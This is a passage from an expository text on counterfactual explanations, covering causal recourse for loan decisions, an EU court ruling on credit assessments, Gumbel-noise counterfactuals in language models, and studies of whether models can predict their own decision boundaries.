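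It is much less clear what it means to change the person. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), social scientists widely regard race as a social construction specific to a context and time, not a physical characteristic. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that causal diagrams with a variable for sex rest on a mistaken view of what sex is. They hold that social relations and meanings constitute the groups that people discriminate against. A diagram that shows only causes and effects leaves this out.

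Baron uses a diamond to illustrate the difference between causing and constituting. If its molecules were not in a tight lattice, the diamond would not be hard. But the lattice doesn't cause the hardness, because being hard consists of having that arrangement. If certain expectations about work and family are similarly part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, we cannot treat them as effects of a woman's sex, or suppose that she had been a man while all of them stayed the same. That change would then fail Woodward's requirement that an intervention make sense for the individual, as turning a raven into a kitten did.

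Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree with defenders of causal models that researchers should be open about their theory of the social world. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) offer principles for stating the hidden assumptions in such counterfactuals under either account. In the loan example, the bank would at least have to say whether it had changed the entry on the woman's form or imagined her living a different life.

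Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that backtracking could help with questions about fairness, since interventions on race or gender may not be meaningful. We would imagine different background conditions rather than someone changing a person's race. But the causal model would still need a variable for race and equations that connect it to everything else, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection would still apply. Editing the recorded value avoids this objection, because a clerk can change one entry on a form without changing the others.

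## What if changing one input would change the others?

A clerk can raise the income on a loan application and leave the savings alone, but someone who really earns more will usually save more too. This difference changes how much income the applicant in the loan example needs. With an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, the applicant is 25 points short. If only the income on the form changes, it has to reach $100,000. If the applicant really earns more, each extra $1,000 of income also adds $300 to savings, which the trained model weights by five, so the score rises by 2.5 points. An income of $85,000 is then enough, because savings rise to $28,000 and the score, calculated in thousands of dollars, is 85 + 5 × 28 = 225.

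"Had your income been 85, you would have been approved" is therefore false if only the income on the form changes, but true if the person's income changes, as long as the savings rule is correct. An applicant who followed the figure of 100 as advice would have savings of 32.5 and a score of 262.5. They would get the loan, but their raise would be two and a half times as large as necessary.

### Had savings been 28

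Interventions and backtracking give the same result for a change to income, because only income's own exogenous variable affects it in the causal model, but they give different results for a change to savings. Suppose the letter had read "had your savings been 28". An intervention replaces the savings rule with savings := 28 and leaves income at 75. The score is 75 + 140 = 215, and the trained model refuses the loan. A backtracker keeps the rule and works out how the applicant would have come to have 28. If the unexplained remainder of savings stays at 2.5, income must have been 85. The score is then 225, and the trained model approves the loan.

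Both answers describe someone with $28,000 in the bank. A $3,000 gift from a parent would lead to the first case, and a better salary would lead to the second.

Backtracking could change the remainder instead of income, since a remainder of 5.5 would also give savings of 28. If we minimise the sum of the squared changes in income and the remainder, treating both as equally variable, income rises by only about 0.8 and the score is 215.8. Among Karimi and colleagues' simulated applicants, however, income has a standard deviation of about 31.6 and the remainder has one of 2.5. If we divide each squared change by the corresponding variance, income rises by about 9.35 and the score is 224.35, which is still less than a point below the trained model's threshold for approval. The applicant gets the loan only if the whole change comes from income.

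### The cheapest set of actions

For people who want a different decision next time, Karimi and colleagues replace the search for the nearest input with a search for the cheapest set of interventions:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x_A) ≠ f(x), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

Here x is the applicant's actual features, f is the trained model's decision, and A is a set of interventions such as do(income = 85). F⁻¹ computes the exogenous values from the features, and F_A solves the equations after the interventions. Applying F⁻¹ and then F_A carries out Pearl's three steps. Further constraints exclude actions the applicant cannot take and unrealistic results.

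The effort an action takes is measured by dividing each deliberate change by that feature's range in the data. The rise in savings from 25 to 28 adds no effort, because it follows from the raise in income. In the loan example, the best action is to raise income to 85, while the nearest input edit is to raise savings to 30. Acting on the edit takes about twice as much effort, although it leads to an input closer to the original.

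Among input edits, the change in income is nearer than the change in savings only if income's range is more than five times that of savings. An intervention has to raise income by only 10, so it is enough for income's range to be more than twice that of savings. The reported costs imply that income's range in the simulated data is about four times that of savings, which is why the two methods lead to different advice.

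The easiest intervention never takes more effort than acting on the nearest edit, because that action is one of the options. Karimi and colleagues also prove that acting only on the features the edit changes will, in general, produce the edited input if and only if those features affect no others. In the loan example, savings affect no other feature, but income affects savings. To match a form with an income of 100 and savings of 25, the applicant would have to earn the extra money and then get rid of the $7,500 that the savings rule adds.

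The advice can fail altogether when effects work against each other. Suppose a farming team learns that a rice paddy at a higher altitude would have a better predicted yield. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, moving the paddy uphill might not change the prediction, because the cooling could offset the gain from altitude.

Replacing an equation sometimes misdescribes what people do. Someone who borrows from family would presumably keep saving out of their salary, so Karimi and colleagues also allow interventions that add to a variable and keep its equation. Suppose the applicant's income rises by 5 and a relative puts 2.5 into the account. If we replace the savings rule with savings := 27.5, the score is 80 + 137.5 = 217.5, which is too low. If we keep the rule and add 2.5, savings are 29 and the score is 225.

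A causal model can also include features that people cannot set directly but that change when other things do. For example, applicants cannot choose their credit score, but it may improve as their savings grow.

Karimi and colleagues tried the method on a German credit dataset, using gender, age, the amount of credit and the time allowed for repayment. The trained model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest input edit made him 38, so he would have had to wait six years. The interventions that took the least effort were to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. For 50 people whom the trained model had turned down, acting on input edits took on average 39 per cent more effort than the best interventions with one type of trained model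 and 65 per cent more with another. But Karimi and colleagues predicted the results of each action using equations they had estimated from the data by linear regression, so the comparison shows how much effort people would save if those equations were true.

Pearl's method calculates what would have happened if the applicant's income had been 85. The result is useful as advice for a future application only if the savings rule, the remainder and the trained model are all the same when the applicant reapplies.

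### When nobody knows the equations

The figure of 85 depends on the 0.3 in the savings rule. If the other numbers stay the same, the income that earns the loan is:

| Effect on savings of each extra dollar of income | Income needed |
|---|---|
| 30 cents more | 85 |
| 20 cents more | 87.5 |
| None | 100 |
| 10 cents less | 125 |
| 20 cents less | No income is enough |

If extra income raises savings, the input edit's figure of 100 is higher than necessary but still sufficient. It would be too low only if extra income lowered savings. An applicant who aims for exactly 85 has no margin for error.

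More data would help to estimate the 0.3, but some uncertainty would remain. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, we cannot in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations, however much data we have, even from randomised experiments.

Their proof uses two causal models with three variables. The first two variables have the same equations in both models:

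- X₁ is 0 or 1, with equal probability.
- X₂ is 0 whenever X₁ is 0. When X₁ is 1, X₂ is 0 or 1, with equal probability.

The third variable, X₃, depends on a random whole number U₃ between 0 and, say, 10, each equally likely. When X₁ and X₂ differ, both models set X₃ to X₂ if U₃ is 0 and to X₁ otherwise. When X₁ and X₂ are equal, one model sets X₃ to U₃ and the other sets it to 10 − U₃. Since U₃ and 10 − U₃ are equally likely to take any given value, the models predict the same frequencies in every survey and every experiment.

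Suppose we observe X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0. In both models, this can happen only if U₃ was 0. Had X₁ been 0, X₂ would still have been 0, so X₃ would have been 0 in one model and 10 in the other. To find out which model is right, we would have to observe the same case with X₁ = 1 and with X₁ = 0.

The savings rule avoids this problem by assuming that the remainder is a fixed amount added to the rest. No data can fully test that assumption. The paper proposes two ways to proceed despite this uncertainty, but both still require a diagram of what affects what.

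One method keeps the assumption of an added remainder but averages over many equations that could fit the data. This gives a range of possible outcomes for the applicant, with probabilities, instead of a single prediction. The search accepts an action only if the trained model's average estimate of the chance of approval is at least 0.5 plus a safety margin, which grows with the spread of the outcomes. The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the action's average effect on people similar to the applicant. This moves the question down one rung on Pearl's ladder, from what would happen to this applicant to what usually happens to people like them.

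In tests on simulated and partly simulated loan data, methods using a single best estimate of the equations often recommended actions that failed or were more demanding than necessary. Averaging over similar people worked better when the remainder was not simply added to the rest of the equation.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) show a similar limit in machine learning. They study sets of causal models that fit the same observations but disagree about some intervention, and prove that no method that learns only from observations can rule out error about such interventions, even with unlimited data. They instead propose carrying out an intervention on which the models disagree, discarding those that predicted the result wrongly, and repeating until no intervention below a chosen cost distinguishes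 the remaining models.

The researchers tested the method on image classifiers trained on pictures of three digits, in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. Ordinary networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels did. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The certificates are guaranteed to be correct only if one of the candidate models is correct. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, twenty further random interventions refuted 69 per cent of the certificates covering that unit.

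A lender can experiment on its trained model in this way, but it cannot raise applicants' pay to see what they do with the money. Even if it could, the experiment would not show what this applicant would have done.

### Advice that backfires

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list four assumptions behind the idea that such explanations are useful:

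- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world.
- The data used for training are enough to put different features on a common scale.
- Decisions in other parts of a person's life do not matter.
- The trained model stays the same over time, gives only yes-or-no answers, and never reverses its response as a feature goes on rising.

The loan example violates the first, because "raise your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or changing jobs. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lender approves people when their income in thousands of dollars plus four times their years in their current job is at least 100. An applicant who earns $80,000 and has been in the same job for three years scores 92. The lender truthfully writes that an income of $88,000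 would have been enough.

The applicant finds a job that pays 90. Their length of employment drops to zero, so their score is 90, lower than before they followed the advice. If they had stayed for another year and received a raise of 4, they would have scored 84 + 16 = 100 and got the loan. The increase in income recommended in the letter was too small for changing jobs and too large for staying, because it was calculated with length of employment fixed at three years.

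How long each change takes also matters. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who could get credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying in a job for six more months. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well just stay in the job. But if they need the money now and can change jobs immediately, income may be the more useful feature to mention, as long as changing jobs doesn't count against them.

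The other assumptions can also fail. A second job might get a student the loan but make them lose a scholarship, and a lender may offer credit at several interest rates instead of just approving or refusing it. To give better advice, the lender would have to know more about the applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender would then be collecting more private information and deciding what is best for the applicant. Offering many explanations avoids some of these problems, but eventually reveals the trained model.

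### Keeping the features consistent

A lender could instead keep searching for nearby inputs but reject any whose features do not fit together. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, argue that it is not enough for the combination of features to be likely. A search might return an input in which a person has gained a master's degree but is still the same age. Many people of that age have master's degrees, so the combination is likely, but this person cannot earn one without getting older.

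They therefore change the distance function. For a feature with no causes in the causal model, the distance is still between the new value and the actual one. For any other feature v, it is between the new value and the value that the new causes predict:

d(x′ᵥ, f(new values of the causes of v))

If income goes up, the search then favours inputs in which savings go up too. But f gives the average savings of people with the same income, so it leaves out what is particular to the applicant. If remainders average zero, as in the simulated loan data, f predicts savings of 22.5 for an income of 75, and the applicant's actual balance of 25 already counts as 2.5 too high. To get the loan without a penalty for departing from f, the applicant would need an income of 90 and savings of 27. Pearl's method requires an income of only 85, because it carries over the applicant's remainder of 2.5.

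The full equations are rarely available, so Mahajan and colleagues also use partial knowledge, such as the fact that age cannot fall or that one feature tends to rise with another. Some limits are personal, such as when someone with a family may be unable to move to another city. For these cases, the researchers train a neural network to generate altered inputs, then adjust it using people's yes-or-no judgments of which are feasible. On census income data and simulated data, both approaches gave more feasible results than methods without causal assumptions or feedback.

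The degree example is less clearly about causes in Pearl's sense. Mahajan and colleagues say that studying takes years and so causes age to increase. But if a university awarded the person a degree tomorrow, they would be no older, so an intervention on education would not change age. The altered input is impossible because of the history that normally leads to a degree, and asking about that history is closer to backtracking.

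*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) objects to the approach from Pearl's side. On this view, we should cut the changed feature off from its own causes and let the other features keep their equations, because otherwise the question seems to stay at association, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder. For "had your savings been 28", cutting savings off from its causes leaves income at 75, which is correct if someone adds money to the account. But keeping a feature connected to its causes does not always reduce a counterfactual to association, since backtracking also takes account of what actually happened to this person.

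### Backtracking with neural networks

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, developed a way to backtrack when the variables include whole images. They assume that the causal diagram is known and train a neural network for each equation. Each network has to be at least approximately reversible, so that they can recover the exogenous values u from the observed ones. They then look for the counterfactual values u\* that

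minimise Σ dᵢ(uᵢ\*, uᵢ) subject to F_S(u\*) = x_S\*

F turns exogenous values into the values of all the variables, S marks the variables in the antecedent, and x_S\* is the values the antecedent assigns to them. The search by Wachter and colleagues is again a special case, here with distance measured between exogenous values.

The digit experiment used images of handwritten numbers in which thicker strokes cause brighter ones. Kladny and colleagues asked what an image would have looked like if it had been brighter. Backtracking also made the strokes thicker, and the results resembled real images from the dataset. Interventions left the thickness unchanged, which produced bright digits with unusually thin strokes. When the question was about thickness, the methods agreed, because thickness has no causes in the diagram apart from its own exogenous variable. The savings and income example follows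 the same pattern.

They also trained the networks with the arrow reversed, so that brightness caused thickness. The answers to questions about thickness then varied with the distance function, although they did not when the arrow was correct. Backtracking therefore requires a correct causal diagram.

The other experiment used photographs of celebrities and four attributes: age, gender, beard and baldness. Kladny and colleagues took a picture of an elderly woman and asked what would have been different if she had had a beard. They limited the search to a few changes. Backtracking changed her gender and kept her age, and baldness then increased because the equations say that older men are often bald. A method that ignored causes also changed her gender but left her baldness as it was. (A causal model with an arrow from gender to baldness invites Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection again.)

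They compared five methods on 500 counterfactuals, using squared distances. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Change in exogenous values | Change in attributes | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 0.498 | 0.611 | 0.301 |
| Backtracking with a wrong diagram | 0.504 | 0.690 | 0.311 |
| Intervention | 0.674 | 0.513 | 0.374 |
| Non-causal search on attributes | 2.304 | 1.778 | 0.984 |
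| Non-causal search on images | 1.286 | 0.852 | 0.153 |

Backtracking scored best only on the change in exogenous values, which it is designed to minimise. Even on that measure, its lead over results from the wrong diagram was tiny compared with the variation between cases. Interventions stayed closer to the original attributes, and the non-causal search on images gave the most plausible results. Kladny and colleagues say that no universal measure of quality exists, because nobody can observe the true counterfactual.

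The method also describes how a person's attributes would have been different, whereas a lender's letter describes how a trained model's output depends on its inputs. One example is a bearded man imagined without his beard. Backtracking simply removed the beard, because many men don't have one. The non-causal search changed his gender, because it had to find other attributes from which its predictor would no longer predict a beard.

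### A refused phone contract

Case C-203/22, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, but the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

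The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. It added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. A national court may therefore accept a counterfactual, but companies do not have to provide one, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention counterfactuals. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, states more loosely that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

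The phrase fits an input edit best. It refers to a variation in the data that the company used, not in the customer's life, and "would have led" refers to the decision already made. The Court's stated purpose for the explanation, to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, also supports this reading. The Court does not discuss how to obtain a better decision. According to an expert appointed by the Vienna court, the data behind the score included date of birth, address and sex. The customer could not change her date of birth, but learning that a different one would have changed the score might help her challenge the decision.

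The Advocate General, who advised the Court of Justice on the case in September 2024, wrote that people should be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. That link is within the assessment, so a company can establish it by running altered data through its system.

US credit law has long required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, but Barocas and colleagues note that a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The kind of counterfactual the Court describes would be more informative.

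The Court's wording does not specify which variation a company should report. Changing the loan applicant's data to "income of 100 and savings of 25" or to "income of 85 and savings of 28" would have led to approval, and the lender can verify either with a single test run of the trained model. Only the second describes what this applicant's income and savings would be after a raise. The lender needs the savings rule to know that, and the judgment does not require the lender to have it.

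## What would a language model have said to a different prompt?

A single test run shows what the lender's trained model would have done with other figures, because the same features always give the same output. But a language model can usually give different replies to the same prompt. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text, such as a user's prompt. Tokens are words or pieces of words, but we can treat them all as words here. Software called a sampler then picks a word at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is finished.

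In a causal model of this process, the probabilities are a fixed function of the text so far, and the random draw is an exogenous variable. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why the draw matters with a reply that gives blue as a favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. To see how the reply would have continued if the colour had been purple, we could change the word and let the sampler draw again. The next sentence might then be "Thanks for asking." But a new draw could also have produced that sentence after "blue", so it doesn't show what the change of colour did. If we repeat the original draws instead, the reply might continue with the colour of lavender.

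Sampling a new reply to the edited prompt shows what replies to it tend to be like, which answers a question about an intervention in a new case. To find what this reply would have been, which is an interventional counterfactual, we can run the model on the edited prompt with the same random draws that produced the original.

### When fresh draws are enough

The difference hardly matters if an edit has a large effect. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding mistake by the language model Gemma-3-27B. A program contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

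If those are the true rates, at most 1 in 26 of the mistaken replies would still have been mistaken after the renaming, whatever we assume about the random draws. But if an edit lowers the rate of some behaviour from 60 to 50 per cent, anywhere from a sixth to five sixths of the replies that showed the behaviour would still have shown it. To narrow that range, we need to know how the random draws behind the original replies relate to those behind the replies to the edited prompt.

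### The Gumbel-max construction

Chatzi and colleagues carry them over with a sampler that keeps all the randomness separate from the model's calculations. It picks each word in three steps:

1. The model gives every word v a score, s(v). The word's probability is exp(s(v)) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all the words.
2. The sampler draws a separate noise value for each word from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value of at most g is exp(−exp(−g)).
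3. It adds each word's noise to its score and picks the word with the highest total.

With Gumbel noise, each word wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Once the noise is known, nothing else is random. Here is a case with only two possible words, in which an edit to the prompt changes the scores but the noise stays the same:

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.0 | 0 |
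| Noise | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Original total | **1.2** | 0.9 |
| Score after the edit | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total after the edit, with the same noise | 0.2 | **1.4** |

The sampler picked the first word, but with the same noise it would have picked the second if the prompt had been edited. With fresh noise, it would pick the second word after the edit only about 62 per cent of the time.

Reusing the same random seed does not always repeat the noise. If we feed part of the old reply back in as input, the sampler starts at a later word, and that word gets the noise that originally went to the first word. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator at every word. If the software always picks the highest-scoring word, there is no noise to repeat, and one rerun shows what the model would have said.

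### When nobody recorded the noise

Usually we have only the text, not a record of the noise. In the two-word case, if the sampler picked the first word, we can infer only that the first word's noise was more than the second word's noise minus 1. After the edit, the sampler picks the first word only if its noise exceeds the second word's by more than 0.5. Of all the noise values that fit the original choice, about 48 per cent lead to the second word after the edit, compared with 62 per cent for fresh noise. With the recorded noise, we could say for certain which word the sampler would pick.

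Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, give a procedure for drawing noise that fits an existing text, which carries out the abduction step in Pearl's method. For each word in the text:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of exp(s) over all the words.
2. For every other word, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that word's score, allowing only values below the winning total.
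3. Subtract each word's score from its total. What remains is the noise.

We can then add this noise to the scores that the edited prompt produces. If the new reply is longer than the old one, we must draw fresh noise for the extra words. Different runs can give different replies, since many noise values fit the same text. But if the scores have not changed, the inferred noise always gives the original word. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) points this out for the same construction in models of sequential decisions. *TACC* (2026) also uses Gumbel noise to infer what produced an observed category, in causal models that are not about language.

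### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

Other samplers produce every word with the same probability but imply different counterfactuals. One common method places the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. Suppose there are three words, and an edit changes their probabilities as follows:

| Word | Before the edit | After the edit |
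|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose the sampler picked B. If the words are in alphabetical order, the point was between 0.4 and 0.6. After the edit, A covers everything up to 0.5, so there is an even chance that A would have replaced B, which is odd because the edit doubled B's probability and raised A's by only a quarter. If B comes first on the line, B would certainly have stayed. The counterfactual therefore depends on the order of the vocabulary, which has no effect on the probabilities.

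With Gumbel noise, B always stays. The construction has a property called counterfactual stability, which means another word can replace the original only if the edit multiplies that word's probability by a larger factor than it does the original's. Some common settings exclude unlikely words before sampling, which can break this guarantee.

No number of test prompts could show which of these samplers produced a reply, because the samplers all give the same frequencies for any given prompt. Tests also couldn't distinguish Karimi and colleagues' two causal models with a hidden whole number. But a sampler is a program, so its developer can look up how it works or choose a different one. If it uses Gumbel noise and someone has recorded the noise, the counterfactual is as definite as one about the lender's model. Otherwise, Gumbel noise is an assumption about how the text was generated.

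Ravfogel and colleagues defend the assumption with a theory of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this theory, each option has a fixed value plus independent noise from a common distribution, and people choose the option with the highest total. If a language model selects among more than two words this way, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. They acknowledge that they are mainly appealing to precedent and that other constructions are also stable.

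### Captain Maeve and an invented census

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on two small language models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for an island that grants a wish and loses everything when she touches its gold. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same and the one after it began the same way, but Maeve then wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the ship's description, only the last few words changed.

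They then took replies to 2,000 questions, changed one word in each, and compared the regenerated text with the original. They did this twice for each reply, once reusing the original noise and once with fresh noise. Reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original for both models and at every setting they tried. It also did so for the sampler that picks a point on a line, but less so than with Gumbel noise.

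They also asked the models for census data on fictional people and changed individual entries. When they changed a person's sex, they regenerated the income twice, once keeping the entries between sex and income, such as occupation, at their original values, and once letting them change too. Beckers draws the same distinction between holding a variable fixed and leaving it alone. In Llama's data, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men. The original data did not show this pattern, because the median income was the same for both sexes.

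### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Ravfogel and colleagues kept the prompt and changed the model. They checked whether altering a single fact in a language model, or steering its replies, leaves everything else as it was, as researchers intend. They generated 500 sentences from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise behind each one, and reused that noise to generate the sentence again with the altered model. Because the noise was the same, any difference came from the alteration.

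The most precise technique altered the model GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, or koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. It still changed unrelated sentences by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Small differences build up because each new word affects the scores of all the later ones.

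The researchers also looked at 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the counterfactual versions mentioned Rome as its location, and other details also changed. For example, a sentence that credited Bernard le Gendre with founding the museum in 1308 now credited Pope Hadrian, in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as side effects or as signs of spurious associations in the model. But if the Louvre had been in Rome, a pope would have been a more likely founder. Asking whether the founder should change is much like asking whether the loan applicant's savings should rise with income.

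### Keeping the words or the meaning

Reusing the noise favours the original words, even when they mean something different in the new text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a text-based game. A language model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion, but in the lion scene option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes the model more likely to pick "2" again, which would now be the reckless choice.

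Their method classifies the original action by its meaning, such as cautious or brave, and carries over the noise behind that classification. It then looks for actions in the new situation that fit the result. They tested it on 250 short biographies, using a version of GPT2-XL steered from writing about men to writing about women. The most probable profession changed in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent when they reused the noise for individual words.

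That result is less impressive than it looks, because the method was set to preserve the profession. When another language model chose the categories, the figures were 12 and 38 per cent. The method also overrides how the software picks words. If someone had recorded the noise in the bear scene, we could work out which option the software would have picked in the lion scene, and it might well have been to face the lion. Pona and colleagues' answer is more useful for finding out whether the software tends to be cautious, but users then have to decide which features matter, as they do with Lewis's similarity ordering.

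*Gumbel Machine*, by McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), reuses noise to help teachers show students how to improve their own work. The researchers infer the noise from a student's text as though a language model had written it, then change the prompt to ask for a higher or lower mark on some criterion. They multiply the noise by a number, β; a larger β keeps the result closer to the student's version. On one set of student summaries, the new texts matched the intended marks much better than those from three other methods, although one of those methods stayed closer to the original. On a set of essays, *Gumbel Machine* did best on both measures.

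This is a practical way to revise a text, but it doesn't show what the student would have written, because the student didn't pick words by adding Gumbel noise to a language model's scores. The researchers' shortcut for inferring the noise also leaves out some values that could have produced the text. In the two-word case, it would require the first word's noise to be above 0, although −0.5 would have been enough if the second word's noise had been −1.

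*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers a language model that carries out a user's instructions in a control system. The software can record the noise used to generate the model's words, but not the randomness in the system being controlled. The method replays the recorded noise and infers the system's randomness to work out what would have happened if the user had given a different instruction.

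### What is the smallest edit to a text?

To explain a reply by the smallest edit to the prompt that would have changed it, we need a way to measure edits. A table of loan data lists its features separately, so we can change one and keep the others. In a text, replacing one word can change several things the text conveys. Changing "she was firm" to "she was stubborn" replaces a single word but changes both the description and the writer's attitude. Sometimes one change also requires another, as when changing "she" to "they" means changing "was" to "were".

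Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word but keep the meaning almost the same. Measures of similarity in meaning have the opposite problem, because they can count a complete rewrite as a small change. Even with an agreed measure, nobody can search every possible text for the nearest one that changes the reply.

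Karvonen and colleagues give an example in which a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when they changed this to "I love being accepted". The new phrase removes the suggestion of addiction, but it is also warmer and more conventional, so we can't tell from this edit alone which difference mattered. More edits can help narrow down the cause. In the coding example, the names "upper" and "lower" also led to the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, which suggests that the cause was names that sound like the ends of a range. But minor rewording can also change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason.

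### Can a model state its own smallest edit?

We can ask the language model for an edit instead of searching for one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician who asks why a model rated a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. The model replies that it would have predicted low risk if the figure had been 110. We can check this by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation. The conversation should be new because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the original answer in view has a large effect on the model's second answer.

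Mayne and colleagues avoided having to measure edits to free text by describing each case with two to four features, such as a person's age and education. They ran seven language models on every possible case, between 1,600 and 1,936 for each of three tasks, so they knew which change was the smallest. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far more than necessary. On average, the models found the smallest change 2.9 per cent of the time. When asked what would have made a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest possible value for every feature in 46 per cent of cases.

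When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models found it 14.9 per cent of the time, but many of their other suggestions were too small to work. When predicting income, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent. An excessive change at least gives a true counterfactual, even if it reveals little, whereas a change that is too small gives a false one.

The model o3 made no errors in 1,000 tests of which case was nearest, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91 per cent of its failed suggestions failed every time, so inconsistency was not the main obstacle either. They also read 30 samples of another model's written reasoning and found no attempt to predict its own answers. It wrote as if a different model would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the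 share of working suggestions only from 21 to 23 per cent.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, returned to ordinary text, asking ten models to edit film reviews or pairs of sentences just enough to change the model's own verdict. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but they tested for the exact smallest change, which Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim to measure. Asking a model to name the key evidence before editing made its edits smaller and closer to the passages people had marked as important, but fewer of them worked. An explanation can therefore look better to a reader while being less accurate about the model.

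Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Mayne and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in training, which had never rewarded models for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation. Karvonen and colleagues later showed models their own replies, asked whether an edit to the prompt would have changed them, and trained the models on the measured results. The models became substantially better at this, including on prompts from a new source and on a different kind of test, where researchers had planted a hint in the question. Since anyone with access to a model can run the edited prompt, the researchers were more interested in whether a model could identify a cause that nobody had thought to test. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

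## Which kind of change do people have in mind?

Suppose the lender in the loan example writes, "Had your savings been $28,000, we would still have refused you." This is true if a parent gave the applicant the extra $3,000, but false if the money came from a better salary. The lender doesn't say where the money would have come from, so readers have to assume a source. Psychologists have studied how people do this, usually by describing a simple device and asking what would have happened if one part of it had behaved differently.

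### The firing squad in the laboratory

Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave students a puzzle with the same structure as Pearl's firing squad. Event A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D definitely occurred. A corresponds to the captain's signal, B and C to the riflemen's shots, and D to the prisoner's death. The students had to say whether D would still have occurred if B had not, and whether A would have. Both answers are yes on Pearl's account and no for someone who backtracks.

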